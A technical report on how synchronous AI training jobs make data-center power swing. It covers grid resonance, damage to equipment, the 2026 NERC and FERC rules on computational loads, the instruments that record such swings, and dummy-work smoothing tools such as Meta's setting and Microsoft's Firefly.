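None of these records shows exactly how fast power falls. Jensen and colleagues write that the fall takes milliseconds, but ten readings per second can show only that it took less than about a tenth of a second. For the example job, a fall of 30 MW in that time means a ramp rate of at least 300 MW per second. The chips' own sensors make the timing even less certain, and would also miss the 5 to 30 Hz ripple that *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* describes within the computing phase.

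### Why a single chip barely shows the cycle

Kimpson and colleagues also measured one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, while it trained at full load. It drew about 370 watts, and its power varied by only a few watts, or roughly 0.4%, over each training iteration. In the example job, a 0.4% dip would be 0.4 MW instead of 30 MW.

The deep dip in power occurs when chips wait for one another. A chip training alone has no others to wait for, so it has work at every stage of the iteration. Measurements on a single card are therefore of very little use for predicting how far a facility's power will swing.

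### Iteration, interruption and end of job

Published figures for "the power swing" often refer to different events. Meta's remark about tens of megawatts, for instance, covered checkpoints, communication, startup and shutdown together. The swing sizes for the example job are as follows.

| Event | Power falls from 100 MW to | Size of the fall | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip in each iteration | 70 MW | 30 MW | 0.3 s |
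| Checkpoint or failure | About 23 MW | About 77 MW | Up to tens of seconds, or longer after some failures |
| End of the job | 12 to 23 MW | 77 to 88 MW | Until another job starts |

The 23 MW figure, from server measurements by Latif and colleagues, fits a checkpoint only if computation stops completely. The 12 MW figure comes from Vercellino and colleagues, who measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100 and 696 watts for one under a stress test, and 64 and 339 watts for each CPU. By those measurements, a server's power falls by 88% when its work ends. The measurements leave out fans, memory and network cards, which keep drawing power in an idle server, so the real fall is probably closer to 77 MW unless the operator switches the servers off.

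Power therefore drops by a similar number of megawatts when a job is interrupted and when it ends. The main difference is that power jumps back by 77 MW within seconds after a checkpoint, but may stay low for hours after the final iteration. The dip in each iteration is less than half as large, but it happens 3,600 times an hour. Each dip involves 2.5 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 640 for a checkpoint that stops the job for 30 seconds.

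### The missing facility trace

According to Vercellino and colleagues, the companies that run the largest sites treat their power data as commercially sensitive. Vercellino and colleagues instead simulate a 10 MW data center by combining measured jobs in one-minute steps. For a job that runs one iteration per second, each step averages about sixty iterations and hides the power swings within them. Wang and colleagues list training across several servers and measurements of whole facilities as future work.

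The largest job with a public power recording in watts used 512 GPUs, and accounts of jobs many times that size lack the details needed to check them. To settle how far power dips, analysts would need a trace from a facility meter, in megawatts, with at least ten readings per second and the number of chips. They would also need a log of iterations, checkpoints and failures to identify the cause of each drop.

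## What harm can the swings do to the grid and to the data center?

Power swings do the most harm when they repeat at a rate at which the grid, or a machine connected to it, naturally oscillates. Each swing then strengthens the oscillation caused by earlier ones. Through this effect, called resonance, a fairly small load can disturb a very large grid.

### How resonance works

All the generators on a grid turn in step, and the power lines between them act somewhat like springs. If one generator gets slightly ahead, it sends more power to the others, which slows it down. It then falls slightly behind, receives power and speeds up again. When some generators swing against others at a particular frequency, engineers call the pattern a mode.

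Damping drains energy from this motion, so a mode dies away after a disturbance. The usual measure is the damping ratio, ζ. When ζ is zero, the oscillation never stops, and below zero it grows by itself. At 1, or 100%, the system returns to rest without overshooting. At 5%, each swing is about 27% smaller than the one before.

A regular push at frequency f, on a system with natural frequency f₀, produces a response that is

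1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²), where r = f / f₀,

times as large as the response to an equally strong but constant push. If the two frequencies match, r is 1 and the factor becomes 1/(2ζ). A damping ratio of 5% therefore gives a factor of 10. At twice the natural frequency the factor is only about a third, almost regardless of damping. Resonance also builds up quickly: with 5% damping, the response is within 5% of its full size after about ten cycles.

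### How well damped is the grid?

Choukse and colleagues write that periodic loads are dangerous even where damping ratios are "greater than one", and that values much greater than 1 are desirable. By the standard definition, a system with a ratio above 1 cannot oscillate, so it cannot resonate. They probably mistook percentages for plain numbers. NERC's *Interconnection Oscillation Analysis* (2019), a study of measured disturbances, reports average damping ratios of 9 to 16% for the main modes of the North American grids and treats anything above 10% as well damped.

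The warning itself survives the correction. The last column below applies 1/(2ζ) to NERC's averages.

| Grid and mode | Natural frequency | Average damping ratio | Factor at resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern, northeast–south | 0.16–0.22 Hz | 9.7% | 5.2 |
| Eastern, northeast–northwest–south | 0.23–0.24 Hz | 12.8% | 3.9 |
| Eastern, northwest–south | 0.29–0.32 Hz | 16.5% | 3.0 |
| Texas, north–southeast | 0.62–0.73 Hz | 9.3% | 5.4 |
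| Western, north–south B | 0.24–0.27 Hz | 13.5% | 3.7 |
| Western, north–south A | 0.37–0.42 Hz | 12.7% | 3.9 |

Damping can be much weaker than average when a grid is under stress. On 10 August 1996, with high temperatures, heavy power flows and several lines out of service, an oscillation in the western grid became negatively damped and grew to about 1,000 MW before the voltage collapsed and the grid broke into four parts. No cyclic load contributed to that event, but a strong one would be most dangerous under such conditions.

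### What vibrates at which frequency

Choukse and colleagues group the power system's resonances into three frequency bands. The measured power swings from training have most of their energy between 0.2 and 3 Hz, a range that covers most of the first band and all of the second.

| Frequency | What vibrates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant regions of a grid, against each other |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants |
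| About 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine's shaft, which twist against each other |

Below 1 Hz, a modest change in a job's cadence can have a large effect. At 1 Hz, the example job is too fast for the Texas mode, and the formula gives a factor of about 0.8. If larger batches slowed the cadence to 0.68 Hz, the factor would be 5.4. Epoch AI's 23-site design has a five-second cycle (0.2 Hz), which falls within the frequency range of the slowest eastern mode.

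Jobs with a long, uneven cycle are harder to keep away from the frequencies of the grid's modes. The production job with the 22-second cycle had spectral lines every 0.045 Hz. An eastern mode near 0.24 Hz with 12.8% damping responds strongly over a range about 0.06 Hz wide. Because that range is wider than the spacing between the job's lines, at least one line would always fall within it, though that line might be weak.

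The danger to turbine shafts is less clear. A large turbine has several heavy stages joined by lengths of shaft, with the generator at the end. A sudden change in power draw changes the generator's resistance to turning, which twists the shaft. Choukse and colleagues describe the 0.2 to 3 Hz band as close to the natural frequencies of shafts, but the shaft frequencies they list start at about 7 Hz.

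Sharp edges in a power trace do contain higher frequencies. The example job's wave at 8 Hz has an amplitude of 2.3 MW, compared with 15.5 MW at 1 Hz. However, variation in the length of iterations spreads each wave over a range of frequencies, and the width of that range grows with the square of the wave's frequency. The 10% variation that Ko and Zhu assumed spreads the 1 Hz wave over 0.06 Hz, but it would spread the 8 Hz wave over about 4 Hz. A shaft with little damping responds only to a narrow range of frequencies, so most of the energy in the 8 Hz wave would not excite it.

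Two other causes of shaft vibration seem more plausible. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* describes a ripple of 5 to 30 Hz within the computing phase, and those frequencies fall in the shaft band. The jolt at the start and end of each dip could also set a shaft vibrating at its natural frequency. The example job would produce 172,800 jolts a day, and metal can crack under repeated stresses far smaller than those that would break it at once.

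Some effects occur without resonance. When load changes rapidly, the local voltage rises and falls, which can make lights flicker, especially on a small or isolated grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* adds that the changing current puts thermal and electrical stress on transformers and power electronics.

### Small sources with wide effects

The best-documented precedent came from a power plant. According to NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), a bad connection to a voltage sensor gave the controls of a steam turbine in Florida a false reading on 11 January 2019. The controls calculated that the turbine was receiving more power from steam than it was delivering as electricity, so they shut the steam valves to keep it from spinning too fast. Output fell, the apparent imbalance disappeared, and the valves reopened after a set time. The false reading then restarted the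 cycle about every four seconds.

The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW for 18 minutes, and power flows as far away as New England swung by about 50 MW. The 0.25 Hz cycle matched a natural mode of the eastern grid, and the plant was located where that mode is easy to excite. Good damping, at 12.9%, limited the resonance. The event caused no serious disruption, but when it ended, several grid operators were considering taking large generators offline for safety.

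Two details of this event bear on what a large training job might do. First, the voltage swings at one substation doubled from about 4 to 8 kilovolts even though the plant's own swings stayed the same size, and NERC could not explain why. Second, no one confirmed the source until several hours after the oscillation had stopped, and it stopped only because plant staff, who were struggling with the valves, shut the turbine down. *Locating the source of forced oscillations in transmission power grids* (2022) still describes finding the source as an outstanding challenge when a disturbance resonates with a natural mode.

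Amplification was stronger in an earlier case, in November 2005, when a failed valve at a plant in Alberta, Canada, caused 20 MW swings at 0.27 Hz, close to a frequency at which the western grid naturally oscillates. Power on the main link between California and Oregon swung by 200 MW, ten times as much as at the source. The example job's 30 MW swing is larger than Alberta's, but its frequency of 1 Hz is not close to that natural frequency.

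Faulty plants caused these oscillations, and staff could shut down or repair the plants. A training run's power draw, however, rises and falls during normal operation, for weeks or months. Cyclic loads have long concerned grid engineers. *A Survey on Forced Oscillations in Power System* (2016) lists 1988 simulations of steel plants, cement mills and a particle accelerator.

The July 2024 event in Northern Virginia was a different problem because it began on the grid. A transmission fault led about 1.5 GW of voltage-sensitive data center load to disconnect within seconds.

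### Simulations of a grid with AI data centers

Ko and Zhu tested their load model on two simplified grids that researchers often use. One represents western North America, with 179 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet) and a total load of 60.8 GW. The other represents part of the northeast, with 140 buses and a total load of 27.7 GW.

Ko and Zhu simulated seven data centers of 1 GW each on the western grid and three on the northeastern one, making up about 11% of each grid's load. In each data center, 80% of the load was constant and 20% was fluctuating AI work, and a single training job made up nine tenths of that AI work. If the model's 30% drop applies to that job alone, the job's power swings by about 54 MW, so the simulated sites were far from extreme. They measured how far the grid's frequency, nominally 60 Hz, moved at each generator.

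| Simulated case | Largest frequency swing, peak to peak |
|---|---|
| Western grid, seven data centers | About 0.2 Hz |
| Same, with half the inertia | More than 0.4 Hz |
| Same, with half the inertia and data centers three times as large | About 0.5 Hz |
| Same, with seven generators replaced by renewables | Less than in the first case |
| Northeastern grid, three data centers | About 0.1 Hz |

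Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning machines to keep turning at the same speed, which slows any change in the grid's frequency. A healthy grid usually keeps its frequency within a few hundredths of a hertz of 60 Hz.

In these simulations, inertia mattered less than whether the training swings matched the frequency of one of the grid's modes. The renewables case had the lowest inertia of all, yet it oscillated less than the unmodified grid because replacing the generators had removed a mode at 1.06 Hz. That mode was located near the data centers, and its frequency was close to the center of the training band. The northeastern grid's response was also smaller, because it had no troublesome modes above 0.5 Hz.

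Narrowing the range of cadences from 0.5–1.5 Hz to 0.95–1.05 Hz made the oscillations larger because more of the load varied at frequencies near the same mode. A wider range, from 0.1 to 2 Hz, gave smaller swings near 1 Hz but added a slow oscillation at about 0.2 Hz. Combining the same 7 GW into three larger sites also worsened the oscillations.

Ko and Zhu found that spreading the data centers out was worse than clustering them, which was the opposite of what they expected. Some of the scattered sites were close to other modes, such as one at 0.85 Hz, and the sites excited several modes at once. Clustering caused a different problem in one run, where the voltage at a bus fell to 84% of normal and the software could not continue.

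They also found that cutting the fluctuations by 50 to 90% was a considerably better remedy on the northeastern grid than raising the generators' damping settings by 20 to 80%, because the extra damping was spread over machines far from the data centers.

The sizes in the table are poor forecasts, mainly because both test grids had unstable modes before Ko and Zhu added any data centers. An unstable mode grows on its own, and the factor 1/(2ζ) does not apply to it. A real grid operator would have to correct such a mode, and the grid-wide modes that NERC measured were all stable. Ko and Zhu did try to separate the effects of the unstable modes from those of the data centers. Near 1 Hz, the grid's frequency closely followed the data centers' load, which suggests that training caused the swings. At lower frequencies it did not, so the unstable modes probably caused most of the swings there.

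The simulations also assume that no site smooths its power. Their load model resembles published traces, but Ko and Zhu had no access to companies' facility data for a direct comparison. The simulations don't represent shaft twisting or equipment wear, so they cannot predict damage. They are more useful for comparing cases, and the finding that frequency overlap matters most agrees with basic physics and with the events of 2005 and 2019.

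### Reports of damaged equipment

The swings may already be breaking equipment at the data centers themselves. The Bloomberg article *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, almost all of whom said the physical stress on facilities was evident. The article supports some of its specific reports better than others.

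| Report | Source | Link to training swings |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries for smoothing power needed replacement within months or even weeks | The Uptime Institute, an advisory body, and unnamed people who work with operators | Direct, since absorbing swings was their purpose |
| Cracked gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis | One unnamed person | Likely, since the site added batteries to reduce strain on the turbines |
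| Cracked turbines at much smaller data centers in the UK | Andrew Cunningham, head of the fuel cell supplier GeoPura | Unclear, since the article does not say what the sites were running |
| Broken cranks on small gas engines | Several unnamed people | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Some sites running only about 80% of the time | One unnamed person in data center finance | Unclear, since many faults can stop a site |

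SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. None of the reports includes a power trace or an engineering analysis of the broken part. Turbines can also crack because of manufacturing defects, overheating, poor maintenance or frequent starts, so the timing alone does not show that training caused the damage.

Several of the named experts also sell equipment that would solve the problem. Drew Baglino, whose company is developing power electronics for NVIDIA's next servers, told Bloomberg that a 1 GW facility may draw 1.5 GW for a split second. Choukse and colleagues confirm that GPUs can exceed their TDP for up to about 50 milliseconds, but add that the power supplies in the rack normally keep these peaks from reaching the rest of the site. A 50% peak across a whole facility would therefore be unusual.

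Simple arithmetic makes the battery reports believable. To flatten the example job to its average of 91 MW, a battery would absorb 21 MW for 0.3 seconds and then release 9 MW for 0.7 seconds. Each cycle moves only 1.75 kilowatt-hours each way, but 86,400 cycles a day add up to 151 megawatt-hours. A backup battery able to run the job for five minutes stores about 8.3 megawatt-hours, so it would go through the equivalent of 18 full charges a day. At that rate, a battery that wears out after 5,000 full charges would last nine months, and one that wears out after 500 would last four weeks. These estimates are pessimistic, because shallow cycles usually wear a battery less than full ones, but they match the reported range.

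On-site generators are more exposed than generators on a large grid because there are no other generators to absorb part of the swings. Suppose a 120 MW plant is the example job's only source of power, and its spinning parts store four seconds' worth of its full output, a typical amount. During each dip, the plant has 6.3 megajoules of surplus energy, enough to speed up its generators by 0.7%. Its frequency would rise and fall by about 0.4 Hz once a second, twice as much as in Ko and Zhu's basic western case, and the shafts would undergo more than 30 million such cycles a year.

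Many more sites may soon be in this position. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 59 data centers, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, that plan to generate their own power, often with gas turbines.

Repairs may cost the facility operator less than downtime. Jason Hoffman of the data center company Switch told Bloomberg that the main loss is the income missed while expensive chips are offline. Prevention also takes time. Chris James's company, Joulent, is developing the power supply for a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas with Chevron. He said that the engineering needed to meet Microsoft's 99.999% reliability target had delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028.

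## What do grid operators now require, and what do they record?

North American regulators are drafting their first standards for data centers as electrical loads. The standards mostly concern information, monitoring and staying connected during faults. So far they set no common limit on how much or how fast a training job's power may swing.

### What a limit can look like

Grid operators can set a maximum ramp rate, which limits how fast power may rise or fall, and a permitted range, which limits how far it may move within a short time. They can also set a limit that applies only to fluctuations within a specified frequency band, and Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as a typical band.

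The example job would exceed a 10 MW range in every iteration, because its power swings by 30 MW. It could draw 100 MW while computing only if it never fell below 90 MW in between. Without smoothing, a job with the same 30% dip would have to shrink to a peak of 33 MW, or about 33,000 H100s.

A limit on the range of power has to apply within a time window, since otherwise no large job could start or stop. Ramp limits cover these slower changes. At 10 MW per minute, the example job would take nearly eight minutes to drop from 100 MW to 23 MW. An operator can plan this gradual reduction for the end of a run, but not for a sudden failure.

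The ramp rate a grid operator measures depends heavily on the measurement interval. At the start of each dip, the example job's power falls at a rate of at least 300 MW per second, or 18,000 MW per minute. But the job's average draw is the same from one minute to the next, because every minute contains sixty identical iterations.

A cap on frequencies between 0.1 and 20 Hz would cover the first twenty of the job's spectral lines, which hold about 98% of its fluctuation energy. If the cap were 5 MW per line, the operator would have to cut the 1 Hz line by two thirds and the 2 Hz line by almost half, while the weaker lines would already comply. This kind of cap can also rule out a swing that a limit on the load's range would allow. A load that moves by 8 MW at 0.24 Hz stays within a 10 MW range, but its frequency matches a mode of the eastern grid that amplifies the swing about fourfold.

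NERC's guidance on large loads also suggests connection requirements, according to *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026). These would be based on how well a site reduces oscillations, on thresholds for variation in power, and on amplitude limits that depend on frequency. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, recommends requirements for ramp rates, slow and fast cycling, and monitoring, drawing on NERC and on Fingrid, Finland's grid operator.

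*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* proposes a different approach, in which the grid operator tests each job before it starts. The operator calculates how far the job would move the grid's frequency, in hertz:

Δf = 60 × B² × P₁ × f / (4πE × √((f_k² − f²)² + (2ζ × f_k × f)²))

P₁ is the amplitude in megawatts of the job's wave at its cadence f. The frequency and damping ratio of a grid mode are f_k and ζ. E reflects the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds, and B depends on how that energy is divided between the two groups of generators that swing against each other. The job may run if Δf stays below 0.05 Hz.

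On a standard model of the New England grid, E is 18,060 megawatt-seconds, B is 0.639 and the mode is at 0.6 Hz. With 5% damping, the example job would move the frequency by about 0.003 Hz at its normal cadence and by 0.028 Hz if its cadence were 0.6 Hz. The job therefore passes in both cases, although it would exceed a 10 MW limit on range.

The limit is lower for jobs with deeper power dips. For H100s that fall from rated power to idle, the limit at resonance is 111,500 chips with 5% damping and 66,900 with 3%. Lengthening each iteration from 1.67 to 2 seconds raises the 5% limit to 423,500 chips, so adjusting a job's timing is an easy safety measure. But the test covers only the grid's frequency, so a job could pass it and still wear out a nearby turbine or disturb the local voltage. The grid operator would also have to know the iteration time in advance.

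### NERC's alert of May 2026

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, sets no limits of these kinds. It is addressed to the companies that plan, own and operate the transmission grid and to those that balance supply with demand. Data center companies are not among them, because NERC was still working on rules to register them.

Recipients of NERC's alert had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalize them for not taking the seven actions it calls essential. These actions concern "computational load", NERC's term for the power demand of computing equipment, whether used for AI training, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary data center work.

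| Action | Who should take it | What NERC wants them to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grid planners | Collect data for models of each site, including its intended use |
| 2 | Grid planners | Study where these loads could make the grid unstable, and what happens if many drop off at once |
| 3 | Planning coordinators | Review a site again if it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use |
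| 4 | Transmission owners | Set up a process for testing sites as they connect |
| 5 | Grid planners and transmission owners | Keep ordinary, quickly cleared faults from cutting off power to these sites |
| 6 | Transmission owners | Install fault recorders or get access to existing ones, and share the data |
| 7 | Grid operators | Set up direct communication with sites and give them instructions to prevent emergencies |

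NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the alert followed large load reductions and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds". But the alert mentions power oscillations only in a footnote, as something that a planner's model of a site can represent. It also says planners should ask for each site's maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute, a unit poorly suited to one-second cycles, as the example job shows. The alert tells planners to find vulnerable areas but gives them no numerical test, and the proposal for testing jobs in advance is partly a response to that.

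The first and third actions could help someone find out where AI training takes place. Under the first, planners should ask whether a site is for training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing, with percentages if it has several uses. NERC's example for the third is a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training facility. But the company itself would supply this information, so a verifier would still have to check it.

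### The proposals of November 2026

Binding rules are coming. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, ordered NERC to file its first standards for computational loads by the end of the year. It also told NERC to submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. In the order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the commission supported the work NERC had begun but wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give.

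NERC posted three draft standards in August. Utility Dive's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reported on 15 October that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reported that NERC and PJM, the grid operator for much of the area between New Jersey and Illinois, each sent proposals to FERC in November. NERC's new standards are not yet in force. Texas RE, which oversees compliance with NERC standards in Texas, estimated that FERC would approve the new ones in the first quarter of 2027.

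The standards apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. When NERC issued its alert in May, it was still considering thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts, which would have covered many smaller sites that the final standards leave out. The example job's facility would be large enough to qualify.

Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarized the August drafts for the Texas grid operator, ERCOT. The first standard, CLO-001, covers connection studies and the data that planners need for their models, including the share of a site's equipment that does computing, and its expected uses or behavior. Owners must update the data at least every 13 months. CLO-002 covers operating data and requires sites to follow a grid operator's instructions. CLO-003 covers protection equipment and recorders.

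As Meier describes them, none of the three limits the size of a power swing. The drafting team chose to start with processes it could adapt from existing standards for generators and transmission lines. Wharton (2026), in *Project 2026-02 Outreach*, explains that the team left matters needing more technical work to a second phase, which begins in 2027. His main example is ride-through, a site's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency.

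Ride-through has become more urgent since 22 July 2026, when an ordinary transmission disturbance caused nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in Virginia to switch to their own generators. PJM (2026) calls this the largest such transfer in its history and says it affected voltage and frequency across the whole eastern grid. The transfer was more than twice the size of the 2024 event in Northern Virginia.

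PJM filed its own proposal on 16 November. It would require computational loads of 50 MW or more to stay connected through specified disturbances. PJM asked for the rules to take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to show that they comply before connecting and operating, while existing sites would generally have a year to do so. PJM serves about 10 GW of such load and expects to add up to 30 GW by 2030.

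Training swings are a separate problem from ride-through. A site that rides through every fault could still run a job that swings by 30 MW every second while the grid is healthy. PJM plans to develop ramp-rate requirements later with the companies that use its grid.

Texas is working on a similar rule, NOGRR282. According to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*, it covers voltage and frequency ride-through for large computational loads. It also covers how they return to normal after a disturbance, because a site that comes back too quickly can cause another one. The recovery requirement is similar to a ramp limit, but it would apply only after a disturbance, not to the power swings of a training job.

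### Which instruments could see a swing

Billing meters are far too slow to capture these swings. They typically record the energy used in each 15-minute period, which would contain 900 iterations of the example job. The meter would show 22.75 megawatt-hours, the same as for a steady load of 91 MW.

A phasor measurement unit is much faster, measuring the size and timing of the voltage and current waves many times a second. It stamps each reading with satellite time so that engineers can compare readings from distant places. ERCOT's *Disturbance Monitoring and System Protection* (2022) lists these units alongside dynamic disturbance recorders, which log similar quantities. In an early draft of its rules for such recorders, ERCOT (2014) specified at least 30 readings per second and clocks accurate to within a microsecond.

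At 30 readings per second, a recorder would take about 21 in each computing phase of the example job and nine in each dip, which is plenty to show the cycle but too few to show exactly how fast power drops. The readings would also be too infrequent for enforcing a frequency cap that extends to 20 Hz. Identifying an oscillation takes more than two readings per cycle, so 30 per second are enough only for frequencies below 15 Hz. Without suitable filtering, a 16 Hz oscillation would look like one at 14 Hz.

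Fault recorders are faster still, but they normally save only short records. NERC's *PRC-002-4* requires at least 16 samples per cycle of the alternating current, or 960 per second on a 60 Hz grid. Recording starts when a trigger detects unusually high current or low voltage. An earlier version of the standard, *PRC-002-2 — Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements*, required each record to last at least 30 cycles, or half a second. The example job's dips lower the current, so they would not normally trigger a recording. If something else did, a half-second record would cover only half an iteration.

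| Instrument | Typical readings | What it would show of the example job |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One energy total every 15 minutes | The same total as a steady 91 MW load |
| Phasor measurement unit or dynamic disturbance recorder | 30 or more per second | Every dip |
| Fault recorder | At least 960 per second, for a short time after a trigger | Usually nothing |

NERC's sixth essential action calls for both of the faster methods, with continuous recording at lower resolution and triggered recording at higher resolution. The continuous record is the useful one for power swings, if it still has many readings per second. The alert gives no single recording rate and leaves the specification to each site.

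An instrument can record an oscillation without identifying its cause. In one published case, engineers traced a 14.7 Hz oscillation on the grid to a data center. A training job would have to run almost 15 iterations per second to cause it directly, far more than any published rate for a large job. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* puts oscillations driven by power converters above 10 Hz and those from training iterations at 0.1 to 1 Hz. The frequency therefore points to the site's electrical equipment rather than training.

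Frequency alone does not prove what causes an oscillation, because *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* also describes a ripple of 5 to 30 Hz within the computing phase. Engineers could distinguish training from a badly adjusted control system by checking whether the oscillation continues when the servers are idle. They could make the same check for a slower oscillation near 1 Hz, where training is the more likely cause.

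### Who must record, and who may see the data

Existing rules don't guarantee a recorder at a data center. NERC's current standard for disturbance monitoring, *PRC-002-5*, applies to transmission owners, generator owners and regional coordinators, but not to owners of large loads. Its predecessor required dynamic recording at certain locations, including generators of at least 500 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts). The nearest recorder to a data center may therefore be at a power plant or substation, where the data center's swings are mixed with those of other loads.

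CLO-003 would change this. Meier explains that under the August draft, whoever owns the main transformer supplying a site must have both a fault recorder and a dynamic disturbance recorder there. The owner may be the data center company, a transmission company, a local distributor or a generator. The data center company must also record when its circuit breakers open and close. If a recorder fails, the responsible company must restore it and submit a plan to correct the problem.

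Under the July draft that Wharton presented, half of the sites already in service would need the new recorders within three years, and all would need them by 1 January 2032. Until then, many of today's training sites may have no recorder of their own unless a grid company installs one voluntarily or requires one as a condition of connection.

The company responsible for a recorder keeps the data and must supply it on request, but the data is not public. In its alert, NERC lists the bodies that should receive such readings to find the causes of grid disturbances: grid planners, regional coordinators, the regional bodies that enforce standards, and NERC itself. A verifier of an AI agreement is not on the list, and would need the company's consent or a separate legal right to the data. Grid companies might also be reluctant to share it, because a detailed power trace can reveal when a customer's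 jobs start, stop and fail.

Sites that never connect to the grid may not be subject to the rules. NERC's proposed definition of a computational load site, quoted by Mali (2026) in *Reliability Compliance Update*, covers only sites supplied through equipment connected to the bulk power system. Many of the 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power could therefore fall outside the definition if they have no grid connection. Their power swings would not disturb other customers, but no grid company would record them.

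CLO-003 places the recorder on the high-voltage side of the main transformer or at the common point where the site connects to the grid. The recorder therefore measures the power drawn by the whole site, after any batteries or other equipment inside have absorbed part of the swings.

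## How does dummy work keep the load steady?

Developers can prevent a dip in power by giving the chips something else to compute while they wait. This dummy work is usually a series of matrix multiplications, which draw a lot of power and can start and stop quickly. The chips discard the results. The example job would draw a steady 100 MW if dummy work completely filled its dips.

The method needs no new equipment, so developers can use it on chips they already have. The difficulty is timing, because dummy work leaves part of the dip unfilled if it starts late and slows the training if it stops late.

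### Meta's "no power plant blow-up" setting

The best-known version is a setting for PyTorch, the open-source software that many developers use to train models. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call it "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1" and write that engineers built it out of desperation. Dylan Patel, who co-wrote their article, had described the setting a few months earlier in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. He says that Meta accidentally published it in PyTorch's public code, and that it makes GPUs "compute fake numbers" while they exchange results. Because Patel contributed to both accounts, neither independently confirms the other.

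Meta's engineers described a tool of this kind in May 2026 but didn't use that name. According to Ardestani and colleagues, users turn it on with a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. The name in the earlier accounts looks like an environment variable, so it may belong to the same tool or to a predecessor.

The engineers first considered starting the dummy work only when a dip began. PyTorch could have signaled the right moments, but that would have required substantial changes to its code. Power readings could also have triggered it, but they were too slow. The power supplies in Meta's racks report an average over one second, and the monitoring system records it every few seconds, which would hide the example job's dips entirely.

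Meta therefore chose dummy work that runs all the time but gives way to training. The program sends a stream of instructions to the Tensor Cores, the GPU's circuits for matrix multiplication. The data stays in registers, small memories beside those circuits, so the dummy work takes up no space in the GPU's main memory or shared cache. The program also times its own instructions. If they take longer than a preset limit, it stops running on that part of the chip, because training is probably using it.

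This tool can draw nearly 800 watts on a GB200, or about 66 MW across the 83,000 chips at Meta's site. It slowed training by less than 3%, but Ardestani and colleagues don't say how much extra energy it used. They also plot the power of a training cluster that spans a whole data center region, and the pulses from training disappear when the tool is on. Without those pulses, the training cycle would be harder for an outside verifier to detect.

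### Firefly

Microsoft's tool, Firefly, starts dummy work only when the chip's activity falls. Choukse and colleagues describe a cycle with four steps:

1. A program on the server's ordinary processors reads each GPU's activity counters about once a millisecond. The counters show how busy the chip is.
2. If activity falls below a preset level, Firefly starts a series of matrix multiplications, with the amount of work adjusted to the power it needs to add.
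3. The dummy work pauses at intervals so that Firefly can read the counters again. The counters give one total for the whole chip, so while dummy work is running they can't show whether training has resumed.
4. If the chip is still busy during the pause, training is back and the dummy work stays off. Otherwise it starts again.

Training and dummy work share the GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs use one GPU at the same time. Without MPS, the GPU would have to alternate between them.

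The counters have to be fast. NVIDIA's more reliable readings arrive only every 100 milliseconds, but Choukse and colleagues want to respond to swings as fast as 20 Hz, which repeat every 50 milliseconds. Even in the much slower example job, a delay of 100 milliseconds would leave the first third of each dip unfilled and make the dummy work run 100 milliseconds into the next computing phase. Power would still drop by 30 MW, and the amplitude of the 1 Hz wave would shrink only from 15.5 to 5.9 MW. With a delay of one millisecond, the wave would almost vanish.

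Power falls when computation ends, not when communication begins. Starting the dummy work from the communication library, the software that carries out the all-reduce, might seem simpler but would mistime it. When computation and communication overlap, the dummy work would start too early and compete with training. It would not start at all during a pause without an exchange, such as a checkpoint.

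Firefly could raise a GPU's power to 100% of its TDP, and with MPS it slowed training by less than 5%. Choukse and colleagues don't publish a power trace of a large job running with Firefly, so there is less evidence of its effect at scale than there is for Meta's tool.

Reading the counters every millisecond used many processor cores and some of the bandwidth between processors and GPUs. The example job, with 100,000 chips, would need 100 million readings a second. This would be a bigger drawback for training that needs those processors for other tasks.

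With MPS, a fault in the dummy work can also crash the training on the same GPU, which is a serious weakness in a synchronous job.

Finally, large cloud providers usually give a customer's software direct control of the rented GPUs, so the provider can't add dummy work without the customer's help. The two may also have to readjust the tool whenever the training job changes. Choukse and colleagues suggest that chip makers could remove much of this work by building the function into the chip's own control software. NVIDIA's newer chips have a built-in power floor.

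### Other ways to find the dips

Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a method that avoids Firefly's regular pauses. A tiny test program runs repeatedly on the GPU while the server times each run. The program finishes quickly when the GPU is idle and takes longer when it has to wait for other work. The method starts dummy work after a short run, changes nothing after a moderate one, and stops the dummy work after a long one, because a long run means that dummy work is competing with training.

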